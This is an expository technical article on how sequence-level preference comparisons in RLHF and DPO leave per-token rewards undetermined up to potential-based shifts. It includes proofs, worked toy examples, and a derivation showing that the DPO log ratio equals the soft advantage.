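# What sequence-level preferences leave undetermined about per-token credit

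## Preferences over whole responses and rewards for single tokens

Preference-based training adjusts a language model using comparisons. People, or other models standing in for them, read two complete answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training then makes answers like the winner more probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) classes it as a post-training method, meaning one that developers apply after a model's initial training on large text collections. It usually follows instruction tuning, which teaches the format of an answer. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions, such as mathematics, is a newer post-training method.

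People who compare answers judge each one as a whole. Much research nevertheless uses their judgments, or models trained on them, to give each word a number for how much it helped or hurt the answer. Researchers call this credit assignment. Whether comparisons of whole answers can support such numbers is a mathematical question.

### Text generation as a decision process

A language model works in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives a vocabulary size of 32,000 to 128,000 entries. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every entry. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and feeds the longer text back in, until it draws a special token that marks the end. The response is the tokens after the prompt, and the *prefix* is the prompt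 plus the response tokens produced so far.

Reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and reward, describes step-by-step activities of this kind as decision processes. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines the process for text. The state $s$ is the prefix, the action $a$ is the next token, and the next state is the prefix with that token added to the end. The state and action fully determine the next state, so the only randomness is in the choice of token. The process starts at a prompt and stops at the end token, after which there is no further reward.

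A model asked "What is the capital of Australia?" might respond "The capital is Canberra." or "The capital is Sydney." The two responses share every prefix up to "The capital is" and none after it. Because each prefix contains its whole history, the prefixes form a tree whose branches never rejoin. The full stop after "Canberra" and the full stop after "Sydney" are therefore the same token in different states, and they may have different rewards.

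The *per-token reward* $r(s,a)$ is a number given to token $a$ after prefix $s$. Its sum over one complete response $y$ of $T$ tokens to the prompt $x$ is the *total*:

$$R(x,y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t).$$

Developers have some choice in how they divide a response's total reward among its tokens. In the classical pipeline, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, a separate reward model scores the finished response, and the last token receives the whole score. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) contrast this outcome reward with process rewards, which are given at the ends of intermediate reasoning steps.

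### From totals to preferences

Training on comparisons requires a rule that connects rewards with choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for the analysis of paired comparisons. Each item has a hidden strength, and it wins with a probability equal to its share of the two strengths combined. If the strength of a response is the exponential of its total, the probability that a person prefers $y^w$ to $y^l$ is

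$$P(y^w \succ y^l \mid x)=\frac{e^{R(x,y^w)}}{e^{R(x,y^w)}+e^{R(x,y^l)}}=\sigma\big(R(x,y^w)-R(x,y^l)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal totals each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives the leader 73 per cent of the choices, and a lead of 3 gives it 95 per cent.

The sum in the exponent goes back to work on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. They then fitted a neural network that assigns a reward to each moment, even though people had judged only whole clips. To do this, they assumed that the probability of preferring a clip depends exponentially on its summed reward. They likened the result to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two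 players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other. They also allowed for a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random, because people still make mistakes when the difference between clips is large.

The formula idealizes how people choose, which is the reason for the random-answer correction. With or without that correction, the individual rewards enter the formula only through the two totals.

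### The DPO loss and its per-token sum

In the classical pipeline the developer first fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model $\pi$ against it. The second step maximizes, for each prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the *reference model*, the fixed model from which training starts. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the new model's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's, and the constant $\beta>0$ sets the weight of the penalty on this divergence. Without this penalty, the model can drift to text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

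This problem has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

We can check this by rewriting the objective as $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$. The optimal model reweights the reference model's responses. If one response's total reward is $\beta$ higher than another's, its odds against the other are $e$ times what they were under the reference model. But $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so even estimating it takes a lot of computation.

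Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, avoids computing $Z(x)$. Solving the equation above for the total gives

$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the last term is the same for both and cancels from the difference. What remains is a preference probability written entirely in terms of two language models. The developer can therefore skip the reward model and train $\pi$ directly to make the recorded choices probable, by minimizing

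$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l|x)}\right)\right],$$

where $y^w$ is the preferred response and $y^l$ the rejected one, and the average runs over the recorded comparisons.

Nothing in this derivation refers to single tokens. They come in because a language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

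$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\beta\log\pi(a_t|s_t)-\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t|s_t)\big].$$

Each bracket is the *log ratio* of one token. It is positive if training has made the token more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if less probable.

Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and a response has three tokens. Training has cut the probability of the first from 0.20 to 0.02, left the second at 0.50 and raised the third from 0.30 to 0.60. Multiplied by $\beta$, the log ratios are about −0.23, 0 and 0.07, which add up to −0.16. The loss depends only on this sum and the corresponding sum for the other response, so any other three log ratios with the same sum would give the same loss.

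The same is true of the updates during training. Roitman points out that one scaling factor multiplies the gradient at every token of both responses, and that this factor shrinks toward zero as the model learns to separate the pair. So the preference label contributes a single number to the update, however many tokens the responses contain. Anyone with the two models can still compute a log ratio for each token with almost no extra computation.

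### Why researchers want credit for single tokens

Per-token credit is hard to determine partly because responses are long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment and related techniques, gives about 500 tokens as a moderate response length in early preference training. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. A single verdict on a response that long gives little information about each token. Common algorithms such as GRPO, which trains on groups of sampled responses, give every token in a response the same credit. Zhang calls this crude but workable for shorter responses.

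*Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the hope that token-level rewards will let an algorithm extract substantially more information from each sampled response, so that training converges sooner and needs less data. It names DPO's log ratios as a prominent source of such rewards.

Uniform credit also penalizes correct tokens. In an example from *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026), a model writes a database query that reads from a nonexistent table called "telefone" instead of "phone". If all tokens share one score, the penalty for this error spreads over the entire query, where credit from other rewards can outweigh it. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) gives examples from ordinary prose. One response lists "Tap water" as the precipitation of a tropical rainforest, and the method concentrates more of the suppression on "water".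 In a better response, which corrects "Greek Empire" to "Ancient Greece", the word "accurately" receives a very high positive weight. Neither method derives its credit from DPO log ratios, but both show the kind of result people hope for from per-token credit.

The other use is explanation, which means marking the words that made a response lose. *TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026) uses the same scores for both purposes. It computes the per-token log-probability difference between the trained model and the reference model on rejected responses, flags tokens whose values lie well above the median for that response, and penalizes only those tokens. It also presents the scores as a transparent view of which parts of a rejected response contributed most to the misalignment. This second use requires more accurate scores, because a penalty can improve training even if it often hits the wrong token, whereas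 an explanation that points to the wrong token has failed.

Reading credit from a DPO model began with a 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues. The original derivation of DPO had treated the whole response as a single action. They derived the same loss inside the token-level process, and argued that a DPO-trained model therefore has a per-token reward, given by the log ratio. To see whether the values were sensible, they trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. A correct summary of one post, about a job interview, mentioned an offer of 38k for an entry-level position. They changed the offer to 250k and the job to a management position, then coloured every token by its log ratio. The colours highlighted both errors and changed little elsewhere. They took this as a sign that DPO can assign credit, but described the evidence as qualitative and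 called for larger studies.

*Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) later built the idea into training. It starts from the observation that one factual error can flip a preference, while filler words rarely matter. The method weights each token's term in the DPO loss by a credit computed from the size of the token's log ratio and the reference model's uncertainty at that position.

### What a data source can identify

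A data source *identifies* a quantity if unlimited data from that source would determine it. Collecting more comparisons makes an estimate more precise, but it cannot distinguish between two answers that fit every possible comparison equally well.

Inferring per-token rewards from whole responses is like inferring the price of each dish from a restaurant bill that shows only the total. If soup and fish together cost 30 euros, the soup may cost 8 and the fish 22, or the soup 12 and the fish 18, and more copies of the same bill would not show which. Bills from other tables could help if soup has one price for everybody: a bill of 16 for two soups would determine both prices. Per-token rewards cannot in general be determined this way, because $r(s,a)$ depends on the whole prefix, as if the price of a dish depended on everything the table had ordered before it. Preference data also contain less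 information than bills, since they reveal only differences between totals.

The gap can hide whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang constructs a case in which a hidden coin flip determines an action and the observed outcome is always success. In one version of the world, the action raises the success rate by one half on average, and in another it lowers it by one half, yet both versions produce identical records. This ambiguity comes from information missing from the text. Comparisons of responses are ambiguous even when the text contains everything relevant, because the data involve only sums of token rewards.

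Researchers have long known that preferences leave whole-response rewards ambiguous, and they have had little reason to worry about it. Christiano and colleagues noted that their data didn't determine the absolute level of the rewards, so they normalized them to an average of zero. The 2023 DPO paper by Rafailov and colleagues proves that two whole-response rewards give the same preference probabilities and the same optimal model if their difference depends only on the prompt. For example, adding 5 to the score of every answer to one question doesn't change the order of the answers or the differences between their scores.

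Comparisons of whole responses also leave open how reward is divided among the tokens within a response, and this freedom is harder to dismiss. Suppose that the total reward for "The capital is Canberra." is 2 higher than for "The capital is Sydney." One per-token reward puts −2 on "Sydney" and zero on every other token, while another puts the −2 on the full stop after "Sydney" instead. Both predict that people will choose Canberra 88 per cent of the time, but only the first penalises the word that a reader would blame. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that token values are not unique under shifts of this type, called potential-based shaping, and adopt the log ratio as a convention.

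## Which per-token rewards give the same preferences

Moving the −2 from "Sydney" to the full stop after it is one case of a general operation. Give every prefix a number $\Phi(s)$, with zero for every finished response. Such a function is a *potential*. A *potential shift* changes each token's reward by the potential after the token minus the potential before it:

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

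where $s'$ is the prefix $s$ with the token $a$ added. In the Sydney case, the potential is 2 at "The capital is Sydney" and zero at every other prefix. The token "Sydney" leads into that prefix, so it gains 2 and its penalty disappears. The full stop leads out of it and loses 2.

Two per-token rewards give the same preference probability for every pair of complete responses to the same prompt exactly when they differ by a potential shift. Rewards that differ only in this way form an *equivalence class*.

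### Why a potential shift leaves preferences unchanged

Take a response $y$ of $T$ tokens to the prompt $x$. Its prefixes are $s_1=x$, then $s_2$, and so on up to $s_{T+1}$, which is the finished response. Adding up the shifted rewards gives

$$R'(x,y)=R(x,y)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=R(x,y)+\Phi(s_{T+1})-\Phi(s_1)=R(x,y)-\Phi(x).$$

The sum telescopes because the potential of each intermediate prefix appears twice, with a plus sign for the token that leads into it and a minus sign for the token that follows. These terms cancel, leaving only the potentials at the two ends, and the potential of the finished response is zero.

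So every response to the prompt loses the same amount, $\Phi(x)$, from its total reward. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two totals, so $\Phi(x)$ cancels. The 2023 DPO paper proved this for rewards of whole responses. The telescoping sum extends the result to per-token rewards, because the potentials at all later prefixes cancel within each response's total.

### An example with four responses

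The ambiguity is easy to see in a language with two tokens, A and B, where every response is two tokens long. The possible responses are AA, AB, BA and BB. The reference model gives A and B equal probability at every step, and $\beta=1$. These last two settings don't affect the preferences, but the DPO log ratio depends on them.

Let AA, AB and BA have a total of 0, and let BB have a total of $-\ln 9\approx-2.197$. Then BA beats BB with probability

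$$\frac{e^{0}}{e^{0}+e^{-\ln 9}}=\frac{1}{1+1/9}=0.9.$$

AA and AB also beat BB nine times out of ten, and the three better responses tie with one another.

Version 1 of the token rewards puts the whole penalty on the second B of BB and zero on everything else. Version 2 is a potential shift of version 1 with $\Phi(\text{B})=-2.197$ and zero at the prompt and at A. In version 2, the first B has a reward of −2.197, a second B after it has zero, and an A after it has +2.197.

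| Token | Version 1 | Version 2 | Any member of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A as first token | 0 | 0 | $\Phi(\text{A})-\Phi(x)$ |
| B as first token | 0 | −2.197 | $\Phi(\text{B})-\Phi(x)$ |
| A after A | 0 | 0 | $-\Phi(\text{A})$ |
| B after A | 0 | 0 | $-\Phi(\text{A})$ |
| A after B | 0 | +2.197 | $-\Phi(\text{B})$ |
| B after B | −2.197 | 0 | $-2.197-\Phi(\text{B})$ |

The two versions predict the same choice for every pair of responses, but they suggest different accounts of what is wrong with BB. Suppose B is a word that readers tolerate once but dislike when it is repeated. Version 1 fits that description, since it penalizes only the repetition. Version 2 instead treats the first B as a mistake that a following A corrects.

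Setting $\Phi(\text{B})=1$ and the other potentials to zero gives another member of the class, in which the first B has a reward of +1, an A after it has −1, and a second B has −3.197. The first B's reward can therefore be negative, zero or positive without changing the preferences.

### Why no other change preserves the preferences

Conversely, suppose that $r$ and $r'$ give the same probability for every comparison of two complete responses to the same prompt. Because the logistic function is strictly increasing, they must also give the same difference between the two responses' totals. So $R'(x,y)-R(x,y)$ is the same number, $c(x)$, for every response $y$ to the prompt $x$.

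Now let $d(s,a)=r'(s,a)-r(s,a)$ be the change in one token's reward, and build a potential by adding up these changes along the path from the prompt:

$$\Phi(s_t)=-c(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}d(s_i,a_i).$$

This gives each prefix exactly one number, because only one path leads to it. Each new token adds its change to the sum, so $\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)=d(s_t,a_t)$, which is the equation for a potential shift from $r$ to $r'$. The changes over a complete response add up to $c(x)$, so the potential at its end is $-c(x)+c(x)=0$, as the definition requires. This completes the proof.

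In the example, versions 1 and 2 have the same totals, so $c(x)=0$ and the potential is zero at the prompt. The reward for the first B changes by −2.197, so $\Phi(\text{B})=-2.197$. The reward for either second token after B changes by +2.197, which brings the potential back to zero.

For any completion of the prefix $s$, the potential $\Phi(s)$ equals the sum of the remaining rewards under $r$ minus the same sum under $r'$. When the potential of the prompt is zero, $\Phi(s)$ is therefore the reward that the shift has moved from after $s$ to before it. In version 2, the potential at B is −2.197 because the penalty comes before B instead of after it.

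The proof uses the assumption that the two rewards give the same preferences only to show that the potential is zero at finished responses. The rest of the proof holds for any two per-token rewards, because on a tree we can add up the differences between them along the unique path to each node. So only the requirement that the potential be zero at finished responses separates rewards with the same preferences from rewards with different ones. Without it, $\Phi(\text{BB})$ could be 2.197, for example, and a shift could erase the penalty and leave all four responses tied.

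In the 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues omit this condition from their definition of equivalent per-token rewards. Taken literally, that definition makes all per-token rewards equivalent. Their theorem supplies the condition by requiring the value function, which serves as the potential there, to be zero at every terminal state.

Neither direction of the proof depends much on the exact choice formula. For instance, Christiano and colleagues' correction for random answers treats one choice in ten as a coin flip, which lowers BA's chance against BB from 0.90 to 0.86. This probability still rises strictly with the difference between totals, so an analyst who knows the error rate could recover that difference, and nothing more, from unlimited data.

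The theorem concerns the model that developers fit, not how people really choose. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to a complex process, since real labels also reflect fatigue, expertise and disagreement about values. If a reader rejects a response because of its single worst sentence, there may be no sum of token rewards that describes the choice well. But a poor fit doesn't make the model's token rewards less ambiguous.

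### How many numbers remain free

The two-token example has six token rewards, two for the first token and four for the second. These give four totals, but comparisons determine only the differences between the totals, which amount to three independent numbers. That leaves three free numbers, the potentials at the prompt, at A and at B.

The same count works for any finite tree. Let $N$ be the number of unfinished prefixes, including the prompt, and $L$ the number of finished responses. Every prefix except the prompt has exactly one token leading into it, so there are $N+L-1$ token rewards. Comparisons identify $L-1$ differences between totals. That leaves

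$$(N+L-1)-(L-1)=N$$

free numbers, one for each unfinished prefix.

The free numbers are a small share of all the token rewards when the vocabulary is large. If the vocabulary has $V$ entries, each unfinished prefix has $V$ possible next tokens, so the tree has $VN$ token rewards and the free numbers amount to one in $V$. This is half in the example, but one in 32,000 with a vocabulary of 32,000.

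If we look at only one response, however, as when colouring its words by their rewards, its tokens can have any rewards at all without changing the preferences. A response of $T$ tokens passes through $T$ unfinished prefixes, each with a potential that can be chosen freely. Choosing the potential just before the last token sets the last token's reward, choosing the one before that sets the second-to-last reward, and so on back to the prompt. The rewards of the alternative tokens that branch off from the response change at the same time, which keeps every comparison the same.

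The potential of the prompt only moves the zero level, so it arguably shouldn't count as a free number. Fixing it makes the response's per-token rewards add up to a definite total, and leaves 499 of the 500 free numbers for a 500-token response.

### What the comparisons do determine

Comparisons don't identify the reward of any single token, but they do identify the difference in summed reward between two ways of finishing a response from the same prefix. A potential shift changes the summed reward of every continuation from prefix $s$ to the end of the response by $-\Phi(s)$, by the same telescoping argument as before. The difference between two such sums is therefore the same for every member of the class.

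If both continuations are one token long, this becomes a contrast between two single tokens. After B in the example, the reward for A is 2.197 higher than the reward for a second B in both versions (0 against −2.197 in version 1, and 2.197 against 0 in version 2). But for the first token, A and B have equal rewards in version 1, while A's reward is 2.197 higher in version 2.

All members share the single-token contrast between two different tokens $a$ and $b$ after the same prefix exactly when both tokens end the response. A shift changes this contrast by the potential after $a$ minus the potential after $b$. If either token leaves the response unfinished, the potential after it is free, and changing that potential alone changes the contrast.

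If token $a$ follows prefix $s$ and token $b$ follows a different prefix $t$, raising the potential at $s$ alone lowers the reward of $a$. It raises the reward of $b$ if $b$ leads into $s$ and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so the contrast between the two rewards changes in both cases. Raising the potential at $s$ also shows that the sign of an individual token's reward is never identified.

Preferences over ordinary text identify even fewer contrasts between tokens than in the example, because real responses finish with a special end token. Only that token can finish a response after a given prefix, so two complete responses can't differ only in their last token unless they stop at a maximum length. With a single end token and no length limit, comparisons of complete responses never identify the difference in reward between two single tokens after the same prefix.

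In the Australian capital example, the data show that the rewards for "Canberra", its full stop and its end token add up to 2 more than those for "Sydney", its full stop and its end token. How much of that difference is assigned to the city names depends on the choice of potential.

### The theorem for general decision processes

Text generation is an unusually simple decision process because each state has only one possible history and actions have no random effects. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves the corresponding results without these simplifications. For each of several data sources, it identifies which transformations of the reward would leave the data unchanged, even if the data were unlimited.

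Two of their theorems bear on comparisons of complete responses. Theorem 3.7 covers a source that gives more information than comparisons, in which the learner observes the exact total reward of every trajectory, meaning every complete run from a starting state. These data determine the reward up to two kinds of change: potential shifts in which every starting state has a potential of zero, and any change to the rewards of unreachable transitions, which are steps that no run from a starting state can contain.

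Theorem 3.9 replaces the exact totals with comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The unreachable transitions remain free, and the potential shift may now be *k-initial*, meaning that all starting states have the same potential $k$, which can be any number. This is because comparisons determine each run's total only relative to a reference run, whose own total remains unknown.

Together, the two theorems show that little of the ambiguity about tokens comes from using comparisons. If people could state the exact total reward of each response in the two-token example, that would fix the prompt's potential and reduce the free numbers from three to two. The potentials at A and B would still be free, and versions 1 and 2 would still be indistinguishable because they have the same totals.

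The condition on $k$ is looser for language models. Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between runs that begin in different starting states, so every starting state must have the same potential, $k$. Preference data for language models normally compare two answers to the same prompt. The theorem then applies to each prompt separately, and $k$ can differ between prompts, like the free $\Phi(x)$ in the proofs above.

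The unreachable transitions matter less. Any token can follow any unfinished prefix, so if a prompt can occur, every step in its tree is reachable. The exception covers only prompts that never occur, and the data don't constrain any of their rewards. The theorem also assumes comparisons of every possible pair of runs, far more than any real dataset contains.

The two settings also differ in how the sums end. Skalse and colleagues study infinite runs, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Their potential shift adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to each reward, and after $n$ steps the discounted shifts sum to $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$. The first term shrinks to zero as the run continues, because the potential is bounded and $\gamma$ is less than 1. Text usually has no discount to shrink this term, but it still vanishes because responses are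 finite and finished responses have zero potential.

Their proof of the converse carries over with the same substitution. They define the potential of a state as the difference between the two rewards' totals over a continuation from that state, and show that it doesn't depend on the choice of continuation. They need to show this when several histories can lead to the same state. With $\gamma=1$ and one history for each prefix, their formula becomes the sum along the path used above. They also note that in a process without randomness, a reward that depends only on the state and the action still does so after any potential shift, because the state and action determine the next state. This holds for text, but in a random process some shifts can make the reward depend on the next state as well.

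Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same class by studying a learner that infers the reward from an expert's actions, with finite runs and no discount. The expert values varied behaviour as well as reward, so better actions are more probable but worse ones remain possible. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that two rewards lead to the same distribution of runs exactly when they differ by a potential shift, with a potential of zero after the last step, apart from changes on events of probability zero. Unlimited samples from such an expert writer would therefore leave the token rewards as ambiguous as unlimited comparisons of complete answers would.

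Skalse and colleagues' results also show that noise in people's choices makes comparisons more informative. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if people choose one response over another 90 per cent of the time, its total reward is 2.197 higher. If they always chose the response with the higher total, the data would show only the order of the responses. In the example, the total of BB could then be any negative number. Skalse and colleagues prove that when comparisons have no noise, multiplying all rewards by a positive constant leaves the preferences unchanged, as the potential shifts do, and that for some decision processes other changes do too.

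### Unchanged optimal policies and unchanged preferences

Reinforcement learning researchers first used potential shifts for a different purpose, reward shaping. Developers often add rewards during training to guide a learner towards a distant goal, but badly chosen ones can lead the learner to collect them at the expense of the original task. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that added rewards avoid this problem if they take the form of a potential difference, because the policies that were optimal without them remain optimal. They also traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to added rewards that don't have this form.

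That theorem is about which behaviour earns the most reward, and by itself it implies nothing about choice probabilities. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant also preserves the optimal policies, as Ng and colleagues note. In the example, however, doubling every reward lowers the total of BB to −4.394 and raises BA's chance of beating it from 90 to 98.8 per cent. Two rewards can therefore have the same optimal policies but belong to different equivalence classes.

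The necessity part of the 1999 result also differs from the converse proved above. Ng and colleagues show that, without further assumptions about the decision process, any other added reward may make the learner's policy suboptimal. For text, the process is fully known because each token extends the prefix. The converse relies on this and does not need to hold for other processes.

In their token-level derivation of DPO, Rafailov and colleagues cite the 1999 theorem to show that rewards in this class have the same optimal policy. They also use the telescoping argument, with one particular potential, to prove that DPO's log ratio, which belongs to the class, gives exactly the same distribution of preferences as the original reward.

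With the KL penalty from the training objective, the optimal model determines as much about the token reward as preferences do. The 2023 DPO paper proved that adding a constant to all the totals for one prompt leaves the optimal model unchanged. Conversely, if the reference model gives every response some probability, the ratios of the optimal model's probabilities to the reference model's determine all the differences between totals for the same prompt. For a fixed $\beta$ and reference model, two token rewards therefore have the same optimal model exactly when they belong to the same equivalence class.

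This is why the ambiguity can be harmless in one use and serious in another. Skalse and colleagues count a data source's ambiguity as unproblematic for an application if all the compatible rewards lead to the same result. The ambiguity is therefore unproblematic for finding the optimal model, because versions 1 and 2 lead to the same one, but not for deciding which B to blame, because the compatible rewards give different answers.

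Even in policy training, the guarantee covers only the optimal policy, not how the learner reaches it. Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that the benefit of reward shaping depends on the learner's initial estimates of future reward and on the task's own rewards. They derived a simple linear shift of the potential that can make shaping more effective. Two rewards in the same equivalence class can therefore lead a learner to the same policy at different speeds.

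### Averaging over length

Long responses have more tokens over which to accumulate reward, so a developer might want preferences to depend on the average reward per token instead of the sum. The probability that $y^w$ beats $y^l$ would then be

$$\sigma\left(\frac{R(x,y^w)}{T_w}-\frac{R(x,y^l)}{T_l}\right),$$

where $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the two lengths. One might hope that the change of rule would also pin down the individual tokens.

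Averaging happens after the rewards are added up, so the potentials in the middle of a response still cancel. In the two-token example, averaging halves the reward gap from $\ln 9$ to $\ln 3$, so BA beats BB with probability 0.75 instead of 0.9. Versions 1 and 2 both give 0.75.

What changes is the role of the prompt. A potential shift still lowers every total by $\Phi(x)$, but it now lowers the average by $\Phi(x)/T$, which is more for a short response than for a long one. The difference between the two averages therefore changes by

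$$-\Phi(x)\left(\frac{1}{T_w}-\frac{1}{T_l}\right),$$

which is zero only if the lengths are equal or $\Phi(x)=0$. Suppose that a two-token response and a four-token response both have a total of zero, so that each wins half the time. Setting $\Phi(x)=-4$ raises both totals to 4. Under the sum rule they still tie. Under the average rule the short response now has 2 per token and the long one 1 per token, and the short one wins 73 per cent of the time.

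Under the average rule, adding the same constant to every token's reward changes every response's average equally and leaves the preferences unchanged. Under the sum rule, adding a positive constant would favour longer responses. When lengths differ, the average rule fixes the potential of the prompt at zero but leaves a uniform bonus per token free, so the prompt's tree still has one free value per unfinished prefix.

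## What the DPO log ratio selects and what it means

Comparisons of complete responses do not determine the reward of any individual token. Anyone with a DPO-trained model and its reference model can compute exactly one log ratio for each token, but that ratio only compares the two models' probabilities. The log ratio belongs to the equivalence class, so treating it as the token reward means choosing one member out of many, for a reason unrelated to how people judge words.

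### Reward now plus a change in prospects

The optimal model for the KL-penalized objective weights each response by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$. Its probability for the next token $a$ after prefix $s$ is therefore the share of weight, among all completions of $s$, that belongs to completions beginning with $a$. The *soft value* expresses the weight of a prefix on the scale of rewards:

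$$V(s)=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{(\text{future total})/\beta}\,\big|\,s\big].$$

The future total is the sum of the rewards still to come, and the average runs over the reference model's completions of $s$. Finished responses have $V=0$. Splitting off the next token gives the soft Bellman equation,

$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{(r(s,a)+V(s'))/\beta}.$$

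Each term of the sum is the weight of one next token. Dividing it by the whole sum gives the optimal model's probability for that token, and taking logarithms gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)}=r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s).$$

The right-hand side is the *soft advantage*. It is the token's own reward plus the change in prospects the token causes, where prospects depend on how the reference model would continue.

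In *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023), Watson, Huang and Heess derived this relation for machines that learn from demonstrations. They first fitted a policy to an expert's actions, then used the log ratio of that policy to a prior policy as a reward for further training. They called this reward "coherent" because the fitted policy is already optimal for it. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) later applied the relation to language-model tokens.

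The soft advantage is $r$ shifted by the potential $V$, so it gives the same preferences as $r$. It is also the same for every reward in the class. If we shift the reward by a potential $\Phi$, the future total after $s$ falls by $\Phi(s)$, and so does the soft value. The changes in the reward and the soft value cancel in the formula for the soft advantage. Unlimited comparisons of every pair of responses therefore identify the soft advantage once $\beta$ and the reference model are fixed.

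### The four responses again

In the two-token example, where the reference model picks A or B with equal probability and $\beta=1$, version 1 puts the whole penalty of −2.197 on the second B of BB. Its soft values are

$$V(\text{A})=0,\qquad V(\text{B})=\ln\frac{1+1/9}{2}=-0.588,\qquad V(x)=\ln\frac{1+5/9}{2}=-0.251.$$

In version 1, the first B has no reward of its own, but it lowers the soft value from −0.251 to −0.588, so its log ratio is −0.336. A first A raises the soft value to zero, so its log ratio is +0.251. After a first B, the log ratio is +0.588 for A and −1.609 for a second B. After a first A, it is zero for both tokens. The trained model therefore chooses B first 36 per cent of the time instead of 50, and after a first B it chooses B again 10 per cent of the time.

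Version 2, which places the whole penalty on the first B, leads to the same six log ratios. Its soft value at B is $\ln 5=1.609$, so the log ratio for the first B is $-2.197+1.609+0.251$, which is again −0.336.

If readers dislike only the repetition, the log ratio penalizes the first B before any error has happened, because the reference model would go on to repeat B half the time. It also gives A after B credit for avoiding the repetition, though readers find nothing special in it. The penalty makes sense as a forecast but is wrong as a description of what readers object to. The colours in Rafailov and colleagues' job-offer example show values of this kind.

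### Why each class contains only one log ratio

The probabilities of the possible next tokens sum to one. If $\ell(s,a)$ is the log ratio, then $\pi(a|s)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{\ell(s,a)/\beta}$, and therefore

$$\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{\ell(s,a)/\beta}=1$$

at every unfinished prefix. Versions 1 and 2 both violate this condition. After B, the average is 5/9 in version 1 and 5 in version 2.

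To see that exactly one member of each class satisfies it, take any reward $r$ in the class and look for a potential $\Phi$ whose shift makes the condition true. Substituting $r(s,a)+\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ for $\ell(s,a)$ and solving for $\Phi(s)$ gives

$$\Phi(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{(r(s,a)+\Phi(s'))/\beta}.$$

If responses have a maximum length and the reference model gives every token some probability, exactly one potential satisfies the equation, so there is exactly one such member. At a prefix where every next token ends the response, $\Phi(s')$ is zero, so the equation determines $\Phi(s)$. The same is true of prefixes one token shorter, because the potentials of all their next prefixes are already fixed, and so on back to the prompt. Since the equation is the soft Bellman equation, the potential is $V$ and the member is the soft advantage.

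The count agrees with this. The class has one free number for each unfinished prefix, and the condition imposes one equation at each.

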